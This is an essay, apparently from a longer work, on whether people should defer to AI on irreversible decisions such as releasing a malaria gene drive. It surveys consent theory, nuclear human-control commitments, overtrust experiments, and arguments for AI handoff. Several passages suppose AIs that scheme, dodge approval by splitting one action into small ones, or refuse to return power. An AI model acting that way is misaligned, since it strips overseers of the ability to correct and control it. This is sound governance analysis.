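Giving people a say cannot mean giving each person a veto. If each adult independently has a 0.1% chance of refusing, a village of 1,000 adults has about a 37% chance of agreeing unanimously, and a region of a million adults has almost no chance. Critics of theories that base authority on consent also object that people sometimes withhold consent for perverse or selfish reasons. A vote or a regional agreement between governments is more realistic.

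An official might instead treat silence as consent. Simmons would allow this only if everyone understands that silence counts as agreement, knows how to object, and can do so easily and without severe consequences. A notice in a newspaper in the capital would probably fail, since many villagers would never see it. Another philosopher, Lea Brilmayer, imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom and proposes a date for a meeting. The directors' silence doesn't amount to consent, because he has no standing to propose anything. An AI that announced a release date would be in much the same position, even if no minister objected.

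A family's staying in its village after a release doesn't show that it consented either. David Hume compared citizens who remain in their country to a man who was carried aboard a ship and stays under the captain's command because he would otherwise have to jump into the sea.

Future generations can't have a say in the decision. They would inherit the altered mosquitoes if the overseer released the drive and probably more malaria if she refused. This is a reason for decision-makers to consider them carefully, but not a reason to prefer one option or to exclude the AI.

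### Choices that change people's values

Some choices change the values by which people later judge them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have it and it may also change what they care about. Her best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. No human can know what a vampire's life is like, and vampires may be glad they changed for reasons they would not have cared about as humans.

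*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies Paul's work to AI advice, along with a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People *opt* when they confront a great and lasting change as their own choice, and *drift* when they move into such a change by small steps without noticing it. Ji worries that an AI can lead people to drift while they appear to be choosing. A ranking or a probability makes a path look settled, although nobody can yet know what it would be worth to the people who take it.

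One of Ji's examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable. AI then changes the entry-level jobs she was training for. Ji's argument is philosophical and does not show how often this happens.

The argument also exposes a weakness in approval-directed agents. Christiano suggested that the imagined overseer could judge an action with hindsight. But suppose 90% of people would approve of the decision ten years later whether the drive was released or refused, because they would have grown used to the world they lived in. Even if the AI predicted this perfectly, the prediction wouldn't help anyone choose between release and refusal.

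For the gene drive, this argument is fairly weak. Almost everyone would consider a child's death from malaria a terrible loss, both before and after a release. The drive might change how people think about wild nature, especially if they grew up among engineered species, but that is a small part of what is at stake. The argument is much stronger for choices that would alter people themselves, or make them permanently dependent on AI to run their society.

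A choice can also have no best answer even if nobody's values change. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Sartre's example of a student who has to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. If the two options were exactly equal, a tiny improvement to one would settle the choice, but it doesn't, so they are not equal.

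Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers can't identify hard choices. Many combine their objectives into one score, using weights that engineers chose, so one option nearly always scores highest. Others list the options on which no objective can improve without another getting worse, but that list doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties. Wang treats language models separately, since they can talk about a choice being hard. Some philosophers dispute the underlying idea of a hard choice and think that a best option always exists but can be difficult to find.

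If Wang is right, an AI can't judge an incommensurable choice better than people do, because such a choice has no right answer. But it can still narrow the options. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They discarded the rules that were worse in every respect and left policymakers to choose among the rest, which traded deaths against regional fairness and other aims. The overseer's AI could likewise discard the drives that were worse in every respect. Her government would then choose between, say, one that should save 12,000 lives a year with a 5% risk to a wild species and one that should save 9,000 with a 1% risk.

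### The case for delegating

The obvious reply is that people dying of malaria care much more about the result than about who decides. In political philosophy, functionalists hold that some ends, such as protecting people from violence and disorder, are urgent enough to justify a state's authority without its citizens' consent. Preventing thousands of children's deaths seems at least as urgent. Raz's own account partly supports the reply, since it implies that a person can act immorally by insisting on her own judgment when she would do better to follow someone else's.

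Democracies also routinely delegate decisions. Voters choose representatives, who hand many decisions to agencies staffed by experts, and few voters want to license medicines themselves. An objection to letting the AI decide therefore needs more support than the fact that it isn't the public.

But voters can remove representatives, and constitutions and courts limit what representatives may do. Even John Locke, who based political authority on consent, thought people could not consent to a ruler having the power to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish them. An AI could meet some of these conditions if a legislature let it decide within stated limits and kept the power to stop it, an arrangement that would suit decisions about bed nets.

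The power to stop the AI would be useless once the gene-drive mosquitoes were in the wild, so the legislature should vote on the release rather than authorise the AI in advance to release them whenever it thinks best. The legislature could still follow the AI's recommendation exactly, because keeping a decision with people settles who may choose to defer without preventing them from deferring.

### Where laws and declarations reserve decisions

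Nuclear weapons are the area where governments have gone furthest in reserving decisions for people. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

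Congress wrote a related policy into the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy protects the human steps between the president's order and a launch, but it barely addresses how far the president may rely on an AI in reaching the decision.

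France and Britain have made a wider commitment to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The word "informing" matters because a president with a few minutes to respond to an AI's warning of incoming missiles may control the decision in name only.

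On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to adopt policies under which such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions are not legally binding, and Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against this one, including the two that had affirmed human control a year earlier.

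The United States voted against the General Assembly resolution on keeping decisions about nuclear use with people. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this vote with the US delegation's objection to another resolution, on military AI in general, which it called a step towards centralised global control of AI. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to a United Nations press release. A government can evidently accept that people should decide on nuclear use and still object to the General Assembly telling it so.

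On 19 October 2026, an Indian representative told a UN disarmament meeting that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). UN talks on weapons that choose their own targets ended in November with a weak agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

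The European Union's AI Act applies to a much wider range of decisions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. But the article reserves very few decisions for people. Its main specific rule covers certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

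These duties do not apply yet. An amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, the rules would probably not cover advice on releasing a gene drive, which doesn't clearly fit any of the Act's high-risk categories.

In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people gain grounds for trusting them. It considers giving them high-stakes power that people could not take back a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid doing so for now wherever possible. This is the company's own policy, and no outside body enforces it.

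### Approval without scrutiny

A rule that a person must decide is of little use if she approves whatever the AI recommends. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested how readily people give way to an AI. Participants in a simulated drone operation briefly saw images that marked people as enemies or civilians, then identified a target from memory and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially.

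The participants did not know that the advice was random, and it may be sensible to listen to another witness when relying on a fleeting memory. Even so, the experiment shows that leaving the final decision to a person can add little. Suppose an operator is right 70% of the time, her adviser disagrees at random half the time, and she switches to the adviser's answer in 60% of the disagreements. Switching turns 21% of all her decisions from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, so her accuracy falls to 58%.

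The bail judges described earlier mostly made the opposite mistake of overruling a useful algorithm too often. A human decision-maker can therefore make things worse by overruling an AI too often or too rarely, and a rule that only specifies who decides doesn't prevent either mistake.

In the gene drive case, suppose the AI has a 10% chance of wrongly recommending release, and the overseer would reject one in 20 of its wrong recommendations. Her review would lower the chance of a harmful release only from 10% to 9.5%. If she rejected half of them, it would fall to 5%. The moral reasons for leaving the decision with her are also much weaker if she signs without thinking, because then nobody with the standing to decide has considered whether the risk is worth taking.

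### An AI that makes people understand

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a way to prevent empty approvals. His short talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* is about a future in which AI systems do what people intend but outperform them at nearly every job. Companies run by AI would work faster than those run by people, and there would be strong pressure to hand over more and more decisions. The same might happen in armies and governments.

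He proposes a "leash" that the AI itself enforces. Before any consequential action, the AI must get approval from a person who understands the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. The AI might have to teach her the background first, and could quiz her. Consequential actions might include large payments and decisions that seriously affect someone, such as firing an employee.

Schulman thinks developers could start on this now, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password would also protect its user from fraud. But he calls the proposal deeply flawed. People would want to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. Once regulators were involved, groups with jobs to protect would press them to forbid AI from doing useful work. He compares this to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

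In a case like the gene drive, a quiz that the AI wrote would leave out whatever the AI had overlooked, and a trial it designed might do the same. An ecologist who opposed the release would write a more useful quiz.

The leash also has the same limitation as approval-directed agents, since the AI would have to hold back if no person could follow its reason for the release, however good that reason was. Weaker versions would let the AI proceed once she roughly understood why it was confident, but then she would be deferring to its judgment again.

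An AI could also avoid asking for approval by dividing one consequential action into many small ones. Breeding the mosquitoes, booking the flights and hiring the field staff might each fall below the threshold. Whoever defines a consequential action would have to count the whole plan as one action.

### More than a signature

The overseer needs time to make a real decision about the drive. If she had to review 1,000 recommendations a year at two hours each, she would need 2,000 hours, about a full working year, and would probably start to skim. If only five of the decisions were irreversible, she could spend 100 hours on each and leave the rest to the AI with occasional checks. An organisation that reserves too many decisions for people may scrutinise the important ones less.

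The overseer also needs information that the AI has not selected for her. Ji points out that a system shapes a decision before it presents the options, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or risk into a probability. The overseer should see which options the AI rejected, how it weighed lives against ecological harm, and what its critics say.

She has to be able to tell a weak case from a strong one, but she doesn't have to be as competent as the AI. The programme could test this by having a separate team insert 20 serious flaws into copies of old proposals and counting how many she finds. If she found only four, her approval of the drive would be worth little, and the programme would need to give her better advisers or choose a different reviewer.

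Finally, the overseer must be able to refuse. A programme can easily drift at this point, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. By the time the proposal reaches her, donors may have paid for the release, the laboratory may have bred the mosquitoes, and the minister may have announced a date. She could still legally say no, but she might lose her job and leave the country with no malaria plan for the next season. She would be freer to refuse if the programme kept next year's budget for nets and drugs in place until she decided, and if the mosquitoes stayed in the laboratory unless she approved their release.

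## What is lost by refusing to defer to an AI that judges better?

An overseer who is free to refuse the AI's advice will sometimes refuse good advice. Suppose, as before, that the AI would make the right decision about a release 90% of the time and the overseer 75% of the time. Over 20 such decisions, she would make five mistakes on average and the AI would make two. Those three extra mistakes are the most obvious drawback of not deferring. She may also decide too late, reject good plans because nobody can understand them, or fall behind people who do defer.

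### The cost of a veto

One compromise is to let the AI decide but give a person a veto. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, discusses this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The blogger compares it to letting a complete beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and argues that if the AI judges better than people do, it will usually be right when they disagree, so a veto will usually do harm.

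If all mistakes are equally bad, giving a veto to an overseer who judges less well than the AI does more harm than good. Suppose the AI recommends 100 irreversible actions, of which 90 are good, and the overseer judges 75% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones correctly. On average she will block 7.5 of the ten bad actions and 22.5 of the 90 good ones, or three good actions for every bad one. Her veto is still worth having if a bad action does more than three times as much harm as a good one does good. That is unlikely for a choice between two brands of bed net, but could easily be true of a gene drive.

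The chess comparison assumes that the person can hardly tell good moves from bad. An overseer who could only guess would block nine good actions for every bad one, so her veto would be much harder to justify.

### Plans that nobody understands

Christiano gives an example of another cost in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, Christiano says, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

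If the accelerator merely fails to work, its owners lose money and some years, and they can build another. So it may be reasonable to approve a design that nobody understands if people are sure that failure would do no wider damage. The overseer can't be sure of that with a gene drive.

Even this overseer still loses something by refusing. Suppose the AI designs ten drives, each equally likely to save any number of lives from 0 to 12,000 a year, and can tell which is best. On average, the best of the ten would save about 10,900 lives a year. If ecologists can follow the arguments for only three, the best of those would save 9,000 on average. By insisting on a design that someone understands, the overseer gives up about 1,900 lives a year. She would give up more if the best designs were also the hardest to follow. Nobody would notice the loss, because there would be no failed release to investigate.

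Her rule also gives her some protection against the AI's errors. In practice, the AI can only estimate how good each design is. The more designs it compares, the more likely it is that the top design ranks first because the AI overestimated it.

Christiano was then working on a way to spare people this choice. In his method, iterated amplification, a human overseer trains an AI with the help of several copies of that AI. The copies improve as the AI does, so she and the copies together should remain smarter than the AI they are training, and they might then understand the accelerator. But Christiano expects her role to become minimal by the end of training. If she approved the accelerator because the copies understood it, she would be deferring to them.

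### Delay without new observations

Waiting could be worthwhile in the two-period model because a trial produces new observations. People who take time to understand an argument learn nothing new about how mosquitoes behave, so that delay helps only if they find a flaw in the argument.

Suppose ecologists would need three years to work through the AI's case for a gene drive that should save 12,000 lives a year. The drive has an 80% chance of being good, and releasing a bad one would do as much harm as 200,000 deaths. If the drive is good, 36,000 more people die because of the delay. On average, the review would prevent at least as much harm as it causes only if the ecologists could detect at least 72% of bad drives by studying the argument alone. They might manage this if the likely flaws were errors of reasoning, but probably not if the danger was a species that nobody had thought to include.

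In an emergency, there may be no time to study the decision. Bentham's Bulldog expects very rapid technological progress to create threats that require decisions faster than any person can make them. If people insisted on understanding each response before approving it, they would in effect be choosing not to respond.

### Rivals who defer

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano says people can't develop AI slowly because others aren't doing so. If property were perfectly secure, he says, a cautious group could keep what it owned and develop AI at its own pace. But most resources are still unclaimed, and whoever advances faster will get more of them. He guesses that without competition the problem might be about a third as large, but it would remain because people would still want the benefits of AI as soon as possible.

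Companies face the same pressure. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to do worse than firms that give AI systems substantial control. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the one with strict oversight grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 20%. After ten years, the slower company's share of their combined size falls from 50% to about 30%.

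A malaria programme has no competitors of this kind, but a neighbouring country could still make the overseer's refusal pointless. If that country's government follows its own AI's advice and releases a gene drive, the modified mosquitoes will cross the border. Expecting this, she might prefer to release a better drive first. The neighbour could reason the same way, and both might release drives that neither would have released alone. An agreement between them would remove that reason to hurry. Christiano thinks the outcome of AI development depends more on how people behave, including whether they can reach such agreements, than on technical research done in advance, but that people's behaviour is harder to change.

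### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions, which would be a handoff rather than deference on one question. The blogger expects them to be better than people in three ways:

- **Virtue.** Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can build AIs with moral aims. So there may be no comparable limit on how honest or compassionate an AI can be.
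- **Intelligence.** People will face very difficult questions, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting most of them on competition.
- **Speed.** AIs could make good decisions in the time available when people could not.

The essay also notes that nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes, such as oppressing people for their race or religion, fighting needless wars and approving of torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that we may be making one now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. In future, people might also ignore the interests of digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), which could vastly outnumber humans.

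AIs that think carefully about ethics might discover such mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that their advice would be enough, because people often keep doing things they believe are wrong. People also tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the remaining mistakes are likely to be the ones they least want to correct. Suppose the AI advised against the gene drive because of its effects on wild animals. The overseer might find this absurd when children are dying of malaria, but if Bentham's Bulldog is right, her reaction is only weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

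The argument from history gives more reason to doubt people than to trust AIs. An AI that learned from human writing may share our moral mistakes, as discussed earlier. People have also corrected some of their worst mistakes, including legal slavery, without an AI's help. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that human decisions have improved a great deal, but doubts they will improve enough before people settle the most important questions about the future.

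The essay doesn't recommend handing decisions over to current systems. Before a handoff, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims. The AIs should also be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they will make. They should have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions first. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system and let AIs decide what to do with more distant resources.

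### Deferring in a hurry

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a different reason for deference. He considers a developer that has very little time to make powerful AI safe. In what he calls full deference, AIs do the safety work described earlier, deal with other serious risks and make the strategic decisions. He thinks this is probably the best available strategy if the developer can't get more time, but he doesn't argue for that claim. He also says that the strategy poses "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better.

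Greenblatt's recommendation depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose full deference has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a less careful rival will soon overtake the developer and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, refusing to defer is more dangerous. If governments could instead agree to a ten-year pause that reduced the risk to 10%, the developer should wait. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on whether the developer really is out of time. A company that wants to go ahead has a motive to believe that it is. He also warns that a company might ignore its own AIs when they advise it to slow down.

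He would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the task requires. More capable AIs would be harder to oversee and control, and more likely to be scheming. They would work faster, but he thinks this would save little time, because people would still need months to prepare for the handover. Suppose the preparation takes six months and the AIs then do work that would take people two years. AIs that work 20 times as fast as people would finish in about five weeks, bringing the total to a little over seven months. AIs that work 500 times as fast would finish in a day and a half, bringing the total to a little over six months.

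Greenblatt also wants people to give up less than Bentham's Bulldog does. The AIs he proposes would obey a group of people or a human-run institution, and would not interfere with its power to change their instructions. People would still make the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make the most important moral decisions, partly because people might make them badly.

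### Twenty irreversible decisions

A small difference in judgment matters more when there are many irreversible decisions. Suppose a government will face 20 of them over the coming decades, and each could end in disaster. The chance of disaster is 2% for each decision if people make it and 1% if the AI does, and the decisions are independent. These figures are stipulated. The probability of avoiding disaster throughout is then

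- 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, if people make all the decisions
- 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, if the AI makes them.

Suppose a government faces 20 decisions, each with a 2% risk of disaster if it relies on its own judgment and a 1% risk if it defers to the AI. It could hardly detect that difference from the results of the 20 decisions, but deferring would reduce the chance of at least one disaster from about one in three to less than one in five.

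Now suppose the AI may have a hidden flaw that would ruin at least one of the 20 decisions. It might, for instance, have the bias towards trying new things that reversible decisions can teach. If f is the probability of such a flaw, the AI's chance of avoiding disaster throughout falls to

(1 − f) × 0.82.

At f = 0.18, this is 0.67, the same as for people, so an 18% chance of one hidden flaw cancels the AI's advantage. A record of reversible decisions might not reveal such a flaw.

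For a single decision, a 1% chance of a fatal flaw in the AI's judgment would cancel its advantage over people. For 100 decisions, it would take a 64% chance, because people's separate mistakes add up. This doesn't make it safer to defer more often, since a flaw is also more likely to ruin at least one of 100 decisions than to ruin a particular one.

So far, the calculation has considered only whether a disaster happens. If the country could survive several, the number of disasters would matter too. People would cause 0.4 disasters on average over the 20 decisions, and an AI without the flaw would cause 0.2. If the flaw caused a disaster in all 20 decisions, a 1% chance of it would make the AI's average about as high as people's.

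People may also have a hidden flaw, such as a moral blind spot. If there is a 10% chance that such a flaw would ruin at least one of their decisions, their probability of avoiding disaster throughout falls from 0.67 to 0.60. The AI would then keep its advantage unless the chance of a hidden flaw ruining its decisions reached about 27%. The argument about humanity's moral mistakes amounts to a claim that the chance for people is well above 10%. Nobody has measured this chance for people or for AI.

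### Handing over is also irreversible

A handoff to AIs would itself be an irreversible and unprecedented decision. The objection to deferring on the gene drive therefore applies even more strongly to a handoff, because a handoff covers many decisions at once.

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that handing over power is irreversible, and wants AIs to show first that they can make good decisions with lower stakes, such as in running a company. But critics of deference dispute that an AI's success where people can correct its mistakes justifies trusting it where they can't. If an AI runs a company badly, the company goes bankrupt, its creditors lose money and its competitors take over its customers. An AI could run hundreds of companies well without anyone learning whether it would avoid a mistake that nobody could correct.

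The essay also calls for a period when people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. Those decisions would be better evidence, because they are more like the ones the AI would later make alone. But there would be few of them, and as with the nuclear crises, 20 decisions without a disaster would rule out only a risk above about 14% per decision. These decisions also wouldn't show how well the AI decides without people to catch its mistakes.

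Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with people is risky too, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for a very long time. Whichever group holds power first, people or AIs, might later pass it to the other, and the blogger doesn't find it obvious that leaving power with people first is less risky. Giving power to AIs would be unprecedented, but so would keeping people in charge of a world full of superintelligent AIs.

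But keeping power for too long is easier to correct than handing it over too soon. People who still have power can hand it over the following year, provided that no catastrophe has happened in the meantime, whereas people who have given it up need the AIs' cooperation to get it back. Suppose 90% of the AIs that people might plausibly trust are sound, and that a sound AI would return power on request 99% of the time, but a flawed one only 20% of the time. Overall, people would have a 91% chance of getting power back, but only a 20% chance if the AI were flawed, which is when they would most need it back.

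### Keeping the power to revoke

Defenders of deference can avoid much of this problem by proposing deference on particular decisions instead of a handoff. The overseer could follow the AI's advice on the gene drive and make every other decision herself. Greenblatt expects people to defer on some tasks well before they defer on everything. For instance, if AIs were good at research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic choices until later AIs were ready.

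Deferring one decision at a time limits how much damage a flawed AI can do, but only if people learn about the first mistake before they defer again. Suppose a government defers to an AI on two irreversible decisions a year, and each takes ten years to show its effects. The government will have deferred about 20 times before it sees the result of the first decision. Taking back the AI's authority at that point would protect only later decisions.

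Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if a handoff happens early, people could take back control through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. They would need to notice that something was wrong, agree on what to do, and still be able to run whatever they took back. The AIs would also have to comply. Greenblatt builds compliance into the design by requiring that AIs always let people change their instructions. That helps if developers can build such AIs and check that they have succeeded.

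Another safeguard in the essay is to let AIs from several companies act only when they agree. This would make it harder for one company to use its AI to seize power. It would protect less against errors that all the AIs had learned from the same sources.

### Would early AIs improve their successors?

The first AIs that people defer to may not have to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes that sufficiently sound AIs would use their authority to build wiser and more trustworthy successors. He calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". AIs that started out good enough would improve over time, just as a ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom.

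To see how much this could matter, suppose there are ten generations of AI, and the first has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| How the risk changes with each generation | Chance that all ten avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|
| It halves | 90% |
| It stays at 5% | 60% |
| It grows by a fifth | 24% |

People could concentrate on getting the start right if they were inside the basin, because most of the danger there comes from the first few generations. Outside it, even a good start would not protect them for long.

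Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it would work or how easily developers could reach it. Making later AIs safe is an open-ended task whose results people can't check well, so it is hard to train an AI to do it properly. The AIs might not be able to tell how much effort the task needs. They would also have to keep up with less careful rivals.

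If the start is good, he puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks successfully at over 90%, with perhaps only a month's lead over those rivals. He attaches a question mark to this estimate, which doesn't include the chance of a bad start. If developers had an 80% chance of a good start, for example, and a bad one always led to disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 72%.

The calculation also assumes that people could tell whether the risk was falling, but they might not know until several generations had passed. Greenblatt notes that a developer could in principle move gradually from very little deference to full deference. A developer in a hurry, however, might make the change quite suddenly, with little time to stop between steps.

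### How small acts of deference add up

Even slow, cautious steps can add up to a change that people can't reverse. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over their economy, culture and government through many small changes. Companies and officials give AIs more work because each change seems useful or because their rivals have already made it. The result may be a permanent loss of control that nobody chose, even if no AI seizes power or disobeys anyone.

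One cause is lost skill. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. This can happen before the AI is able to do the job.

Suppose the malaria programme employs 40 planners who can decide where to send nets and insecticides. It starts to follow the AI on these decisions under a contract that it can cancel every year. Each year 10% of the remaining planners leave, and nobody replaces them because the AI does their work. After ten years, 14 are left. The government can still cancel the contract, but it would then have to run the programme with about a third of its original planners, and it might need years to train more.

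The planners who remain would probably be out of practice. If they were right 85% of the time at the start and 70% after ten years, the AI's advantage would have grown even if the AI had not improved. The overseer would have more reason to defer every year, partly because she had deferred in earlier years.

The programme would also come to depend on the AI in other ways. The AI might choose warehouses, delivery routes and reporting systems that only it could manage. When something went wrong, the overseer might need a second AI to explain what the first had done. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar dependence in government, where politicians may ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Officials would still formally make the decisions, but they might need more AI to review the AI's work.

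Kulveit and colleagues also argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AIs did most of this work, people would have less power to resist decisions that harmed them. They could still vote, but a strike would achieve little, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Some states funded by oil revenue already show a similar pattern.

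If people tried to protect themselves by giving the state more power over AI companies, they would depend more on the state just as it came to need them less. Legal limits on what AIs may decide would help for a while. Kulveit and colleagues recommend some, but they expect most such limits to be stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A country that kept strict limits might also become poorer and weaker than its neighbours.

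Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the forces that speed the process up. People also strike, protest, vote governments out and reject technologies they dislike. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Fear of powerful AI could provoke a major social conflict before the AI arrives. The path towards disempowerment might therefore divide or reverse.

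Resistance of this kind is plausible in the malaria case. After one disastrous season of AI-planned spraying, villagers might turn the spray teams away and the minister might bring back human planners, though that would work only if enough of them were left. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, but reply that companies that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Both sides are reasoning from general mechanisms and past examples, and neither has measured how quickly people lose control or how strongly they would resist. Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers start measuring the loss of control, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AIs mostly make.

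A programme can remain able to stop deferring to an AI if it pays human planners to stay in practice. Suppose the AI's plans prevent 1,000 more deaths a year than human plans would, spread evenly over ten districts. If the programme left one district to its human planners each year, about 100 more people would die there annually. It could avoid most of those deaths by having the planners write a complete plan for the district before they saw the AI's, and then using the AI's plan unless they had found a mistake in it. The programme would still have to pay 40 planners for work it seldom used, and a government short of money might soon cut their jobs.
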